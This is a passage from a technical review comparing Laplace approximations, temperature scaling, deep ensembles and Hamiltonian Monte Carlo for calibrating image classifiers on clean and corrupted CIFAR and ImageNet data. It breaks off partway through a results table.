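Daxberger and colleagues note that the probit formula ignores how logits vary together. An image with a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the other 99 has a top probability of 0.97. If every logit has a variance of 8 and they all rise and fall together, the correct average is still 0.97, but the probit formula divides the logits by 2.04 and gives 0.34. With only two classes, the same division would lower the top probability from 0.9997 to 0.98. The error is larger with 100 classes because the other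 99 together gain much more probability when the logits shrink.

If two logits tend to move in opposite directions, the formula gives too much confidence instead. This may have happened with last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10.

The excess softening may have a second cause. The paper's appendix gives the probit formula with a factor of $\pi/2$ in front of the variance, whereas the usual factor, found for example in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), is $\pi/8$. The printed factor is four times the usual one and would lower the top probability to 0.08 in the example with 100 classes. It may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used it, it would help explain why KFAC did badly on clean images and well on corrupted ones.

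Pal and Rai's convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was also far too underconfident with the same combination of linearised all-layer KFAC, the probit approximation and a prior precision set by marginal likelihood.

KFAC and the sampled method also differ in more than their covariance matrices. Antorán and colleagues gave KFAC a separate prior precision for each layer and the sampled method a single $\alpha$ with the g-prior. MacKay's update oscillated with KFAC, so they had to set KFAC's precisions with a different optimiser. Any of these differences could have contributed to KFAC's wider Gaussian.

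### Results on corrupted images

Antorán and colleagues then applied the corruption test at all five severities. They plot the NLLs as curves without printing the values. On clean images, the ensemble had the lowest NLL, the sampled method improved on the MAP network, and KFAC was worse than the MAP network. Under strong corruption, the sampled method was best, slightly ahead of KFAC, and both Laplace methods did better than the ensemble.

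Results for a different model give a sense of how hard these images are. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports the scores on CIFAR-100-C of a packed ensemble, which fits four small networks into a single ResNet-50:

| Severity | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 1.318 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 59.5% | 1.720 | 0.071 |
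| 3 | 52.6% | 2.102 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 45.4% | 2.535 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 35.4% | 3.135 | 0.183 |

Lower confidence helps a great deal when a model is wrong on nearly two-thirds of the images. The earlier forecasters with fixed confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 scored equally well at an accuracy of 77%, and the packed ensemble's accuracy is below that even at the lowest severity.

Last-layer KFAC was again the most successful of the additional baselines. It was competitive with the ensemble on clean images and with the sampled method on corrupted ones. Diagonal Laplace predicted poorly on every task because the procedure for choosing its prior precision diverged towards very small values, which made the Gaussian too wide.

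Antorán and colleagues also plotted results for the sampled method using Monte Carlo averaging instead of the probit approximation. The change brought its NLL close to the ensemble's on clean images but raised it on corrupted images. The sampled method's reported advantage over the ensemble under strong corruption therefore applies to the probit version, which overstates the uncertainty on clean images.

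### Joint predictions

The ensemble no longer led on joint NLL. With five different images per group, its joint NLL was 31.1, compared with 29.4 for KFAC and 26.8 for the sampled method. KFAC did best with two images, but the sampled method clearly beat it with four and five. Last-layer KFAC matched the sampled method in those last two cases, within the reported errors.

Changing the temperature cannot produce these gains. A MAP network's joint NLL is its ordinary NLL times the number of positions in the group, which is 10 for two different images and 40 for five. To match the sampled method's 5.14 on groups with two different images, a temperature-scaled MAP network would need an ordinary NLL of 0.51. The best single network in the 2020 comparison had 0.80 at its best temperature, and even the ensemble of five here had 0.90. The posterior samples therefore contain information that a single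 temperature-scaled prediction lacks.

However, the ensemble was at a disadvantage in this test because it had only five sets of weights, while the Laplace methods had 64. A joint prediction scores well if at least one set explains all the labels in the group, and on average the joint NLL falls as the number of sets grows. An ensemble of 64 networks would have done better, but it would have required far more training. The joint test also used only clean images, so it does not show how well the samples represent uncertainty about corrupted ones.

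### ImageNet

To test whether the method works on a larger problem, Antorán and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Each round took about 26 hours on a TPU-v3, a specialised processor for neural networks. This limited them to six rounds and a single run, so there are no error estimates.

The prior precision fell to about 150 in the first round and then drifted down to 114 without settling. Antorán Cabiscol expects this estimate to be too large. Stochastic gradient descent starts from zero weights and moves slowly in some directions, so it stops with $\bar\theta$ too short, which makes $\gamma/\lVert\bar\theta\rVert^2$ too large. Antorán and colleagues therefore also tried a value ten times lower, 11.4. For KFAC, they tested a fixed precision of 10,000 and separate precisions fitted to each layer.

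| Different images | MAP | Sampled, α = 114 | Sampled, α = 11.4 | KFAC, fixed | KFAC, fitted | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.917 | 1.449 | 1.493 | 0.815 |
| 2 | 9.35 | 7.81 | 5.61 | 6.29 | 6.29 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 18.73 | 15.07 | 10.68 | 12.11 | 12.25 | 13.27 |
| 4 | 28.09 | 22.42 | 16.15 | 19.87 | 20.49 | 20.03 |
| 5 | 37.42 | 29.79 | 21.98 | 29.84 | 31.22 | 26.94 |

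With the precision that the algorithm selected, the ensemble beat the sampled method on every measure. With a hand-picked precision of 11.4, the sampled method had the best joint NLLs by a wide margin. Antorán and colleagues chose this value after seeing the downward drift, and lacked the resources to check where the drift would end. The result shows that a good precision exists, but not that the algorithm can find it at this scale.

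The tenfold change in precision lowered the single-image NLL by only 0.007, but cut the joint NLL for two images from 7.81 to 5.61. Single-image scores on clean data are therefore a poor way to judge whether the Gaussian has the right width, and tuning the precision on them could produce very different posteriors.

For single images, the sampled method closed only 10% to 16% of the gap between the MAP network and the ensemble, compared with about two-thirds on CIFAR-100. Antorán and colleagues quote a similarly small gain for ELLA, another approximation to the Laplace covariance, which lowered the NLL of a different ResNet-50 from 0.962 to 0.948. A likely reason is that the ImageNet network's confidence needed less correction. The network's NLL of 0.936 is close to the 0.938 that a single ResNet-50 reached at its best temperature in the 2020 comparison.

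### How much of the gain could be softening

No baseline on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet used temperature scaling, so it is unclear whether the sampled method did well on corrupted images because its logit variances were larger there or because it lowered confidence on all images.

The probit result is the most direct evidence for general softening. Switching from Monte Carlo averaging to the probit formula only discards the covariances between logits and adds no information about an image. Discarding them lowered confidence in this experiment, and NLL became worse on clean images and better on corrupted ones, as it would at a higher temperature. At least part of the sampled method's advantage under shift therefore comes from an approximation error that happens to help there.

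KFAC showed the same pattern more strongly. It was underconfident at every confidence level on clean images, and Antorán and colleagues attribute its good scores on corrupted images to its "consistent overestimation of uncertainty".

Lower confidence could even give a single network a better NLL than an ensemble that classifies more images correctly. Suppose that both spread their remaining probability evenly over the other 99 classes. An ensemble that is right on 38% of strongly corrupted images and gives its predicted class a probability of 0.7 has an NLL of 3.73. A single network that is right on only 35% but gives its predicted class a probability of 0.4 has an NLL of 3.64. Laplace's lead over the ensemble is therefore weak evidence that it detects when images are corrupted.

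Better scores on both clean and corrupted images don't show that the Laplace approximation does more than temperature scaling, which can also improve both for an overconfident network. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave the most uncertain predictions of all their methods on out-of-distribution images, even though it has no information about how unusual an image is beyond what is in the logits.

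The argument that linearised Laplace does more than soften predictions rests on the variance formula. With a Gaussian over all the weights, fog that disturbs the early layers can increase the logit variance even if the final features look ordinary, which is impossible with last-layer Laplace. But last-layer KFAC was competitive with the sampled method on corrupted images, so including the other 99.5% of the weights did little to improve NLL. The paper does not report the average logit variance at each severity, which would show whether the variance rises with corruption at all.

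A fitted temperature might not have matched the sampled method. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that a temperature tuned on clean ImageNet images worsened a single ResNet's results on corrupted ones but helped ensembles of more than three networks. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was overconfident on clean images, so fitting a temperature would have lowered its confidence and probably its NLL under corruption too. Fitting one to the ensemble, which was slightly underconfident on clean images, would have raised its confidence and probably worsened its results under strong corruption. Antorán and colleagues could have fitted temperatures for both the single network and the ensemble on the 50 labelled images they used to tune last-layer KFAC.

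## Laplace against a single fitted temperature on CIFAR-100-C

On CIFAR-100-C, a MAP network with one temperature fitted on clean images had a lower NLL than a new method called tubular low-rank Laplace. David compared the two on the same trained networks, a comparison that Antorán and colleagues did not run. Tubular Laplace had the lower ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images, but not on badly corrupted ones.

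### How tubular Laplace works

Tubular Laplace averages the predictions of 25 networks whose weights differ slightly from the MAP weights. It perturbs the weights only in the 30 directions in which the training loss curves upwards most steeply. Ordinary Laplace, by contrast, spreads its Gaussian widest in directions where the loss is flat.

The perturbations start from points on a short path through weight space. The path leaves the MAP weights in a random direction outside the 30, and each step also moves slightly down the slope of the loss to keep the loss low. For each network, the method picks one of 40 points $a_t$ on the path at random and draws

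$$\theta = a_t + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{30} \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{h_i + \lambda_i}}\; u_i$$

The $u_i$ are the 30 directions, and the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. $h_i$ is the curvature of the average training loss along $u_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the prior precision along $u_i$. David chose the scale $\beta = 4$ from six values by NLL on 5,000 held-out clean images.

The method runs the original network without linearising it. It recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics of every sampled network on clean training images, so it gets none of the benefit of adapting these statistics to corrupted images.

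The curvature determines the directions of the Gaussian but has little effect on its width. David also used the held-out images to choose a prior precision of about 245 for the layers before the last. In the three networks David examined, curvature made up at most 9% of the precision in any direction. The steepest direction had a curvature of about 20, which gives a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{265} \approx 0.25$. Ordinary Laplace sums the loss over all 45,000 training images, so the curvature would be about 900,000 and the standard deviation about 0.001. The width of the Gaussian in tubular Laplace therefore comes mostly from the held-out images, as a fitted temperature does.

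### Results on clean images

David trained a ResNet-18 five times on CIFAR-100, for 50 epochs each time. The comparison included the method of Faller and Martin, here called low-rank Laplace, which also uses 30 directions but linearises the network. The SWAG baseline was a reduced version that stores only a variance for each weight. The ensemble had five networks.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
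|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 |
| Temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 |
| Tubular Laplace | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.013 |
| Low-rank Laplace | 74.3% | 0.985 | 0.041 |
| Last-layer Laplace, sampled | 72.4% | 1.356 | 0.262 |
| Last-layer Laplace, probit | 73.9% | 1.492 | 0.368 |
| Dropout | 74.2% | 0.953 | 0.048 |
| Diagonal SWAG | 74.4% | 1.040 | 0.096 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 | 0.017 |

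The fitted temperature averaged 1.38, and temperature scaling alone achieved about nine-tenths of tubular Laplace's improvement in NLL. Tubular Laplace had the lower ECE on all five networks, so that difference is unlikely to be noise. Temperature scaling had slightly lower class-wise calibration error, so tubular Laplace's calibration advantage is limited to confidence in the predicted class.

Low-rank Laplace also needed validation data to set the width of its Gaussian. David multiplied the covariance by a factor chosen by validation NLL. The options included 1, which leaves the covariance unchanged, but the chosen factor was 0.03 for four networks and 0.1 for one. Without this scaling, the Gaussian made the predictions too uncertain.

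The ranking changed on other network designs. Dropout had a lower NLL than tubular Laplace on a WideResNet-16-4 (0.910 against 0.944) and on a VGG-11 (1.135 against 1.248). Tubular Laplace still had a lower NLL than the MAP networks, which scored 1.026 on the WideResNet-16-4 and 1.377 on the VGG-11.

### Why last-layer Laplace failed

Both last-layer versions had higher NLL and ECE than the MAP network they started from. They used KFAC and a prior precision of about 4.9, chosen by marginal likelihood. David describes their Gaussians as far too wide. If nearly all of the calibration error was underconfidence, their average confidence was about 0.46 with sampling and 0.37 with the probit formula, compared with 0.84 for the MAP network.

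The two versions use the same Gaussian over the logits, so they differ only in how they turn the logits into probabilities. The probit formula tends to soften the probabilities too much with 100 classes, which may explain its higher ECE.

The Gaussian was too wide partly because David computed its curvature from only 5,000 training images and did not scale it up to the full 45,000. In a direction where the full training set gives a curvature of 90, the 5,000 images would give about 10. With a prior precision of 5, the variance would be $1/15 = 0.067$ instead of $1/95 = 0.011$. Fitting last-layer Laplace to the whole training set would avoid this problem.

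David then chose the prior precision by validation NLL, searching from 0.0001 to 10,000. The best value was 10,000, the highest in that range, for all three networks in this test, with both sampling and the probit formula. At that precision the predictions are nearly the same as the MAP network's, with an NLL of about 1.04 and an ECE of 0.096. David concludes that the tested form of last-layer Laplace gives no useful improvement in calibration on CIFAR-100 unless it collapses to the MAP network.

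That result is hard to explain. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL to 0.960, and the probit formula would have had exactly the same effect if every logit had a variance of about 2.3. The predictions were much too soft at a precision of 4.9 and hardly softened at all at 10,000, so the average softening must have been about right at some precision in between. If the NLL was no better there, either the wrong images' predictions were softened or something went wrong in the search.

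Last-layer Laplace also clearly lowered the NLL on CIFAR-100 in tests by Pal and Rai and by Antorán and colleagues. So David's failure is better evidence about the risks of a badly scaled Gaussian than about last-layer Laplace in general.

Last-layer Laplace with the probit formula was nevertheless the best at telling CIFAR-100 images from house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.870 for temperature scaling, 0.867 for tubular Laplace and 0.849 for the MAP network. David ranked images by the entropy of their predicted probabilities, which measures how widely the probability is spread. A temperature can change the AUROC because, with more than two classes, it can change which of two images has the higher entropy.

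### One temperature on corrupted images

David tested three of the networks on all 19 CIFAR-100-C corruption types at all five severities. Each network kept the temperature fitted on its clean validation images, and tubular Laplace kept its scale from the same images. The test did not include last-layer or low-rank Laplace.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 47.1% | 2.776 | 0.234 | 0.747 |
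| Temperature scaling | 47.1% | 2.390 | 0.118 | 0.691 |
| Tubular Laplace | 47.3% | 2.464 | 0.118 | 0.689 |
| Dropout | 47.5% | 2.554 | 0.172 | 0.707 |
| Diagonal SWAG | 47.3% | 2.774 | 0.234 | 0.745 |
| Deep ensemble | 50.9% | 2.292 | 0.114 | 0.650 |

The shares of the NLL gap between the MAP network and the ensemble that temperature scaling and tubular Laplace closed are

$$\frac{2.776 - 2.390}{2.776 - 2.292} \approx 80\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2.776 - 2.464}{2.776 - 2.292} \approx 64\%$$

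Temperature scaling had a lower NLL than tubular Laplace on all three networks, by 0.061 to 0.086, though David notes that three networks are too few for a strong statistical claim. By Brier score the two methods were almost equal, and each closed about 60% of the gap. Since NLL is more sensitive than the Brier score to very small probabilities, tubular Laplace probably gave the true class a very small probability more often.

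An ECE of 0.118 is still a large error. If nearly all of it is overconfidence, the temperature-scaled network has an average confidence of about 59% but is right only 47% of the time. Someone who trusted its probabilities would expect about 411 errors in 1,000 corrupted images and would find 529. The MAP network would have an average confidence of about 70% at the same accuracy.

The ensemble's ECE was hardly lower, so a method can come close to it and still be poorly calibrated. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, a deep ensemble of wide residual networks reached an ECE above 0.16 on CIFAR-100-C. The paper's own method, which forms an ensemble within one network through its normalisation layers, stayed near 0.05 to 0.06 at every severity.

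### Results by severity

The NLL advantage of temperature scaling over tubular Laplace grew with the severity of the corruption:

| Severity | NLL, temperature | NLL, tubular | NLL, ensemble | ECE, temperature | ECE, tubular | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.534 | 1.540 | 1.358 | 0.057 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1.972 | 1.998 | 1.811 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 2.304 | 2.352 | 2.183 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
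| 4 | 2.739 | 2.841 | 2.677 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 3.399 | 3.589 | 3.429 | 0.196 | 0.209 | 0.201 |

Temperature scaling's lead over tubular Laplace in NLL grew from 0.006 at the lowest severity to 0.190 at the highest. If uncertainty about the weights had made tubular Laplace's predictions less confident on the images that most needed it, that lead should have shrunk as severity increased.

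The ECE values show the same pattern, although the differences are small. Assuming both methods were overconfident throughout, average confidence fell from about 0.68 at severity 1 to 0.51 at severity 5 for the temperature-scaled network, and from about 0.67 to 0.52 for tubular Laplace. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points over the same range, so neither method lowered its confidence nearly enough. The fixed temperature did slightly better because the MAP network's logits already change on corrupted images.

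At the highest severity, the temperature-scaled network also had an NLL 0.03 lower than the five-network ensemble, although the ensemble classified 34.4% of the images correctly and the single network 31.4%. The NLL difference is smaller than the variation between networks, so it is best treated as a tie. The tie still matters for interpreting linearised Laplace's lead over an ensemble under strong corruption, because here a single network matched the ensemble's NLL without any Laplace approximation.

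Tubular Laplace's weakness may come from its choice of directions. David acknowledges that the method does not target directions that the training data barely constrain but that affect predictions on other data. Those are the directions in which a posterior should represent uncertainty about unfamiliar images.

A small regression test on a noisy sine wave illustrates this. David computed full linearised Laplace and measured how much of its predictive variance came from the 30 directions that tubular Laplace keeps. Those directions accounted for 99.8% of the variance within the range of the training data, but only 68% outside it. Leaving out the other directions raised the NLL only from 0.057 to 0.068, so the missing variance did not matter much in this test. It might matter more for a classifier with millions of weights, but David did not run the equivalent test on CIFAR-100-C.

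### Random directions work almost as well

David tested whether the high-curvature directions were necessary by replacing them with 30 random ones. In the first version of this test, random directions left the network close to the MAP network, with an average NLL of 1.033 and an ECE of 0.093. The search chose a scale of 20, the largest available, for all seven random sets, so it may have stopped too soon and made curvature seem more important than it was.

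David later repeated the test with scales up to 300 and a matched prior, using only perturbations centred on the MAP weights. The selected scales were 60 or 100 for random directions and 3 or 4 for high-curvature ones. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the predictions, so a random perturbation has to be much larger to soften the predictions by the same amount.

| Directions | Average NLL | Average ECE |
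|---|---|---|
| High-curvature | 0.958 | 0.023 |
| Random | 0.953 | 0.045 |

Random directions had lower NLL than high-curvature directions on all five networks, though the 95% interval for the average difference includes zero. High-curvature directions had lower ECE on all five. Curvature therefore helped match confidence to accuracy on clean images but was not needed for a good NLL. David did not test the random directions on corrupted images.

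The path made even less difference. Centring all the perturbations on the MAP weights gave an NLL of 0.958 and an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.956 and 0.016 for the full path. The networks at the end of the path predicted a different class from the MAP network on only 5% of validation images.

The scale $\beta$ mattered most. The ECE was 0.067 at $\beta = 2$, 0.014 at $\beta = 4$ and 0.206 at $\beta = 10$, where accuracy had also dropped to 70%. Like a temperature, $\beta$ softens the predictions by an amount fitted to clean validation images, but a temperature cannot reduce accuracy.

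Tubular Laplace also takes far more computation and storage than temperature scaling, which stores one number and runs one network. Storing the 30 directions at all 40 points takes about 54 gigabytes, or 1.35 gigabytes with the MAP weights as the only centre. Prediction requires 25 networks, each with its own batch-normalisation statistics.

### ImageNet and human labels

In David's ImageNet comparison, temperature scaling did better than tubular Laplace centred on the original weights. David started from a publicly available ResNet-50 and split the 50,000 validation images into two halves, one for tuning and one for evaluation. The results are averages over ten such splits.

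| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.1% | 0.964 | 0.038 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.1% | 0.951 | 0.021 |
| Tubular Laplace | 75.8% | 0.970 | 0.025 |

All ten splits use the same network and the same images, so they show only that the result does not depend on how David divided the data. On one split, increasing the number of directions from 30 to 100 did not improve the NLL or the ECE. David recommends temperature scaling when calibration is the only aim. Unlike temperature scaling, tubular Laplace provides a set of sampled networks, whose disagreement a user could examine.

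David also tested whether tubular Laplace is uncertain about the same images as people. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image. On the 5,607 images that people did not label unanimously, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human answers to the predictions was 0.618 for the MAP network, 0.463 for tubular Laplace and 0.462 for a deep ensemble. The ensemble was clearly better by Brier score. The test did not include a temperature-scaled network. The MAP network was overconfident on these images, so a higher temperature might have produced much of the same gain.

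### Why temperature scaling did better than in 2019

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling was worse than both deep ensembles and dropout under shift. In David's test, the ensemble was still ahead on average, but temperature scaling beat dropout by 0.164 in NLL and 0.054 in ECE. Dropout's slight NLL advantage on clean images also disappeared under corruption.

The results differ partly because the 2019 study reports medians and quartiles over the corrupted test sets, while David reports means. Softening the predictions helps most on the worst corruptions, which affect a mean more than a median. At the upper quartile of the 2019 results on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling closed about four-fifths of the NLL gap to the ensemble, the same share as in David's test.

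The networks may also have needed different temperatures. A network that is very overconfident on clean images gets a high temperature, which also helps on corrupted images. David's CIFAR-100 networks had a clean ECE of 0.096 and a temperature of 1.38, while the ImageNet network had an ECE of 0.038 and a temperature of only 1.13. A low temperature would explain why temperature scaling hardly improved the median NLL on corrupted ImageNet in 2019.

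The rival methods were also weaker in David's test. The ensemble had five networks instead of ten, and David fixed the dropout rate at 0.2, whereas Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings on CIFAR-10. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Other recent comparisons

Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026 each leave out Laplace, corrupted images or the fitted temperature. The last-layer CIFAR-100 results described earlier, from Mucsányi and colleagues and from Pal and Rai, are for clean images. In *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025) tested new training methods on CIFAR-100 but included last-layer Laplace only on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their shift test for CIFAR-100 was to detect images from Tiny ImageNet, which has different classes.

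Last-layer Laplace made predictions far too soft in David's test, but it does not always do so. Singh and colleagues found that it changed little on clean CIFAR-10, with an NLL of 0.303 compared with 0.308 for ordinary training, and an ECE of 0.035 compared with 0.039.

Faller and Martin tested their low-rank method on four types of corruption, but on CIFAR-10 rather than CIFAR-100. They used a KFAC estimate of the covariance to choose 200 directions.

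| Corruption | NLL, MAP | NLL, low-rank | ECE, MAP | ECE, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.527 | 0.490 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.354 | 0.341 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Impulse noise | 1.861 | 1.660 | 0.233 | 0.203 |

Every score improved, but most of the calibration error under impulse noise remained. Choosing a subset of individual weights instead of combined directions left the scores close to those of the MAP network. Faller and Martin did not test temperature scaling here, so the gains could again come from making predictions less confident in general.

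Recalibration can do better than a single temperature on CIFAR-100-C. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* compares a single temperature with several alternatives, including an adaptive form of temperature scaling. The adaptive form had the lowest average ECE at all five severities among the methods that use no images from outside the training distribution. It also beat a method that does use such images. A Laplace method claimed to recognise corrupted images should therefore be compared with adaptive temperatures as well as a fixed one.

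## Whether a more exact posterior predicts better on corrupted images

Near-exact sampling from the posteriors of small networks suggests that a more exact posterior does not predict better on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, the samples predicted better than a large deep ensemble on clean images, but no better than one ordinary network on corrupted ones. A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a single Gaussian around one solution, but this may not be why it does poorly under shift.

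### Near-exact sampling

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 20-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path over the log posterior in many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the error from the finite step size. If it runs for long enough, its samples follow the true posterior, whatever its shape.

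Izmailov and colleagues ran three independent chains and discarded the first 50 samples of each, keeping 720 samples in total for CIFAR-10 and 120 for CIFAR-100. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 TPUs. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

The networks trained on 40,960 images without random crops or reflections, so their accuracy is low by usual standards. They used a normalisation layer that treats each image separately, so outdated batch-normalisation averages cannot explain the results under corruption.

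On clean images, HMC had the best accuracy and NLL on both datasets, ahead of an ensemble of 50 networks, though the paper shows this for CIFAR-100 only in a chart. HMC did not have the best calibration on CIFAR-100, where SVI was particularly well calibrated and the ordinary network had the worst ECE.

The corruption test used only CIFAR-10, with 16 corruption types at all five severities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, so it is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1. For HMC, it compares one chain with the other two.

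| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Total variation from HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| SVI | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Cyclical SGLD with momentum | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.194 |

Corruption lowered HMC's accuracy by 19 percentage points, the ordinary network's by 12, and SGLD's by 11. Under the strongest pixelation, HMC was 44% accurate and the ordinary network 69%. The cyclical sampler came closer to HMC than plain SGLD did, but was less accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian method's improvement under corruption may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly.

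HMC's predicted probabilities were less affected than its accuracy. ECE results were mixed across corruption types, and HMC's average NLL at the highest severity was only slightly worse than the ordinary network's. HMC was also better than the deep ensemble at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853. Good detection of unfamiliar images therefore doesn't guarantee accurate classification of corrupted ones.

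### Weights that the training images leave free

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the problem to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. Consider a two-class model with the logit $a = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is a pixel that is black, and therefore zero, in every training image. The data carry no information about $w_2$, so if the prior treats the two weights as independent,

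$$p(w_1, w_2 \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w_1 \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(w_2)$$

Suppose $w_2$ has a standard Gaussian prior and the data fix $w_1x_1$ at 2 for some image. When the pixel is black, every sampled model gives the true class a probability of 0.88. If noise raises the pixel to 3, the logit becomes $2 + 3w_2$, and about a quarter of the sampled models predict the wrong class. Their average probability for the true class falls to 0.72.

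The MAP network still gives 0.88. Weight decay shrinks $w_2$ to zero and the data don't counteract this, so the network ignores the pixel. A deep ensemble has the same protection because it averages MAP networks.

In this linear model, averaging still gives the right class because the errors are symmetric around zero. Hidden layers can remove this symmetry. Suppose the pixel feeds two ReLU units that receive zero input from the rest of the image, and each unit lowers the true class's logit by 2 per unit of output. When the pixel rises to 3, each unit switches on only if its weight is positive, so any error lowers the logit. With independent standard Gaussian weights, the average probability for the true class drops from 0.88 to 0.37, which makes the prediction wrong.

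Pixels that are always black are common in MNIST but not in photographs. However, the argument also applies to any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training. If two pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, the relevant combinations are within the small patches that each filter is applied to. Neighbouring pixels in clean photographs are nearly equal, and random noise makes them differ.

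Experiments on MNIST support the explanation. In directions where the training images hardly varied, the HMC weights had almost the same distribution as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation worsened the HMC predictions but not those of the MAP network. The explanation fits blur less well than noise, because blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike, yet the HMC samples for the residual network also did badly under blur. Unused units in later layers can cause the same problem, but Izmailov and colleagues analyse these in less detail.

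### Changing the prior

Their proposed repair, the EmpCov prior, makes the prior narrow in the directions where the inputs do not vary. For the first layer it is

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha S + \epsilon I)$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, or of the patches for a convolutional layer, and $\epsilon$ is small. In the two-pixel example, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ gives $w_2$ a standard deviation of 0.01, so a pixel value of 3 typically moves the logit by only 0.03.

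With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, HMC with this prior was about as good as a deep ensemble of ten networks in NLL and ECE. No other HMC version achieved this consistently, but it had lower accuracy than the MAP network on images with altered contrast. On MNIST, it raised the accuracy of a convolutional network under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it helped little with fog or changed brightness.

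Those corruptions raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights, and a large negative shift can make the ReLU units that follow output zero. A second prior, which pulls each filter's sum towards zero, greatly improved results under fog and brightness on MNIST but not under Gaussian noise. Each prior helps with the kind of corruption it was designed for, so a user has to know roughly what kind to expect.

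Another option is to sharpen the posterior by raising it to a power greater than one, which concentrates the samples around well-fitting weights. In the first HMC study, sharpening closed the gap to ordinary training on noisy MNIST digits. In the later CIFAR-10 tests, it helped under noise but improved results only marginally across all corruptions, and it clearly reduced accuracy on clean images.

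*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the prior depend on both the training images and the test image, so the posterior can change when the inputs do. Shifted images are usually unavailable during training, so the method simulates them by drawing different subsets of the training data. Subsets of clean photographs can differ in content, but none contains fog or sensor noise, so it is uncertain how well the method prepares a network for CIFAR-100-C.

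### How far the argument applies to Laplace

Neither HMC study tested a Laplace approximation, but one that uses the full curvature matrix can have the same problem. Although its Gaussian is centred on the MAP weights, it is as wide as the prior in directions that the training data do not constrain. Running the original network with weights sampled from this Gaussian therefore adds the same random errors as HMC, unless a tuned noise scale keeps the samples close to the MAP weights, as in the 2020 comparison on CIFAR-100.

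Linearised Laplace benefits from the same free directions. Its mean logits are those of the MAP network, so a corrupted pixel adds variance without moving the mean. In the first example, it would lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.72 and keep the right class. Izmailov and colleagues show an equivalent result for Bayesian linear regression, where a shift outside the training subspace increases the uncertainty without changing the mean prediction. This is the best theoretical reason to expect linearised Laplace to respond to corruption in a way that a fixed temperature cannot.

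How much of this variance is kept depends on the approximation. Suppose two pixels are always equal, the curvature for each weight is 99, and $\lambda = 1$. The full Gaussian has a variance of 1 along the direction in which one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. A diagonal Gaussian has a variance of 0.01 there, because it leaves out the fact that the two weights can offset each other. Last-layer Laplace includes only the free directions in the final layer, such as the weights of a feature that was zero on every training image.

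The EmpCov prior could even harm linearised Laplace by removing the variance used to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The g-prior of Antorán and colleagues does roughly the opposite, letting a weight vary more when the data provide less curvature for it. Izmailov and colleagues tested their priors only with HMC, where reducing variance in directions that the data don't constrain protects accuracy.

### Closeness to HMC and quality of predictions

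Seligmann and colleagues used the published HMC samples to measure how well methods that need less compute reproduce the posterior's predictions on CIFAR-10. They used a diagonal Laplace approximation over the last layer and computed its predictions with 50 weight samples instead of the probit formula.

| Method | Total variation from HMC, clean | Total variation from HMC, severity 1 | NLL, clean | NLL, severity 1 |
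|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.172 | 0.238 | 0.296 | 0.518 |
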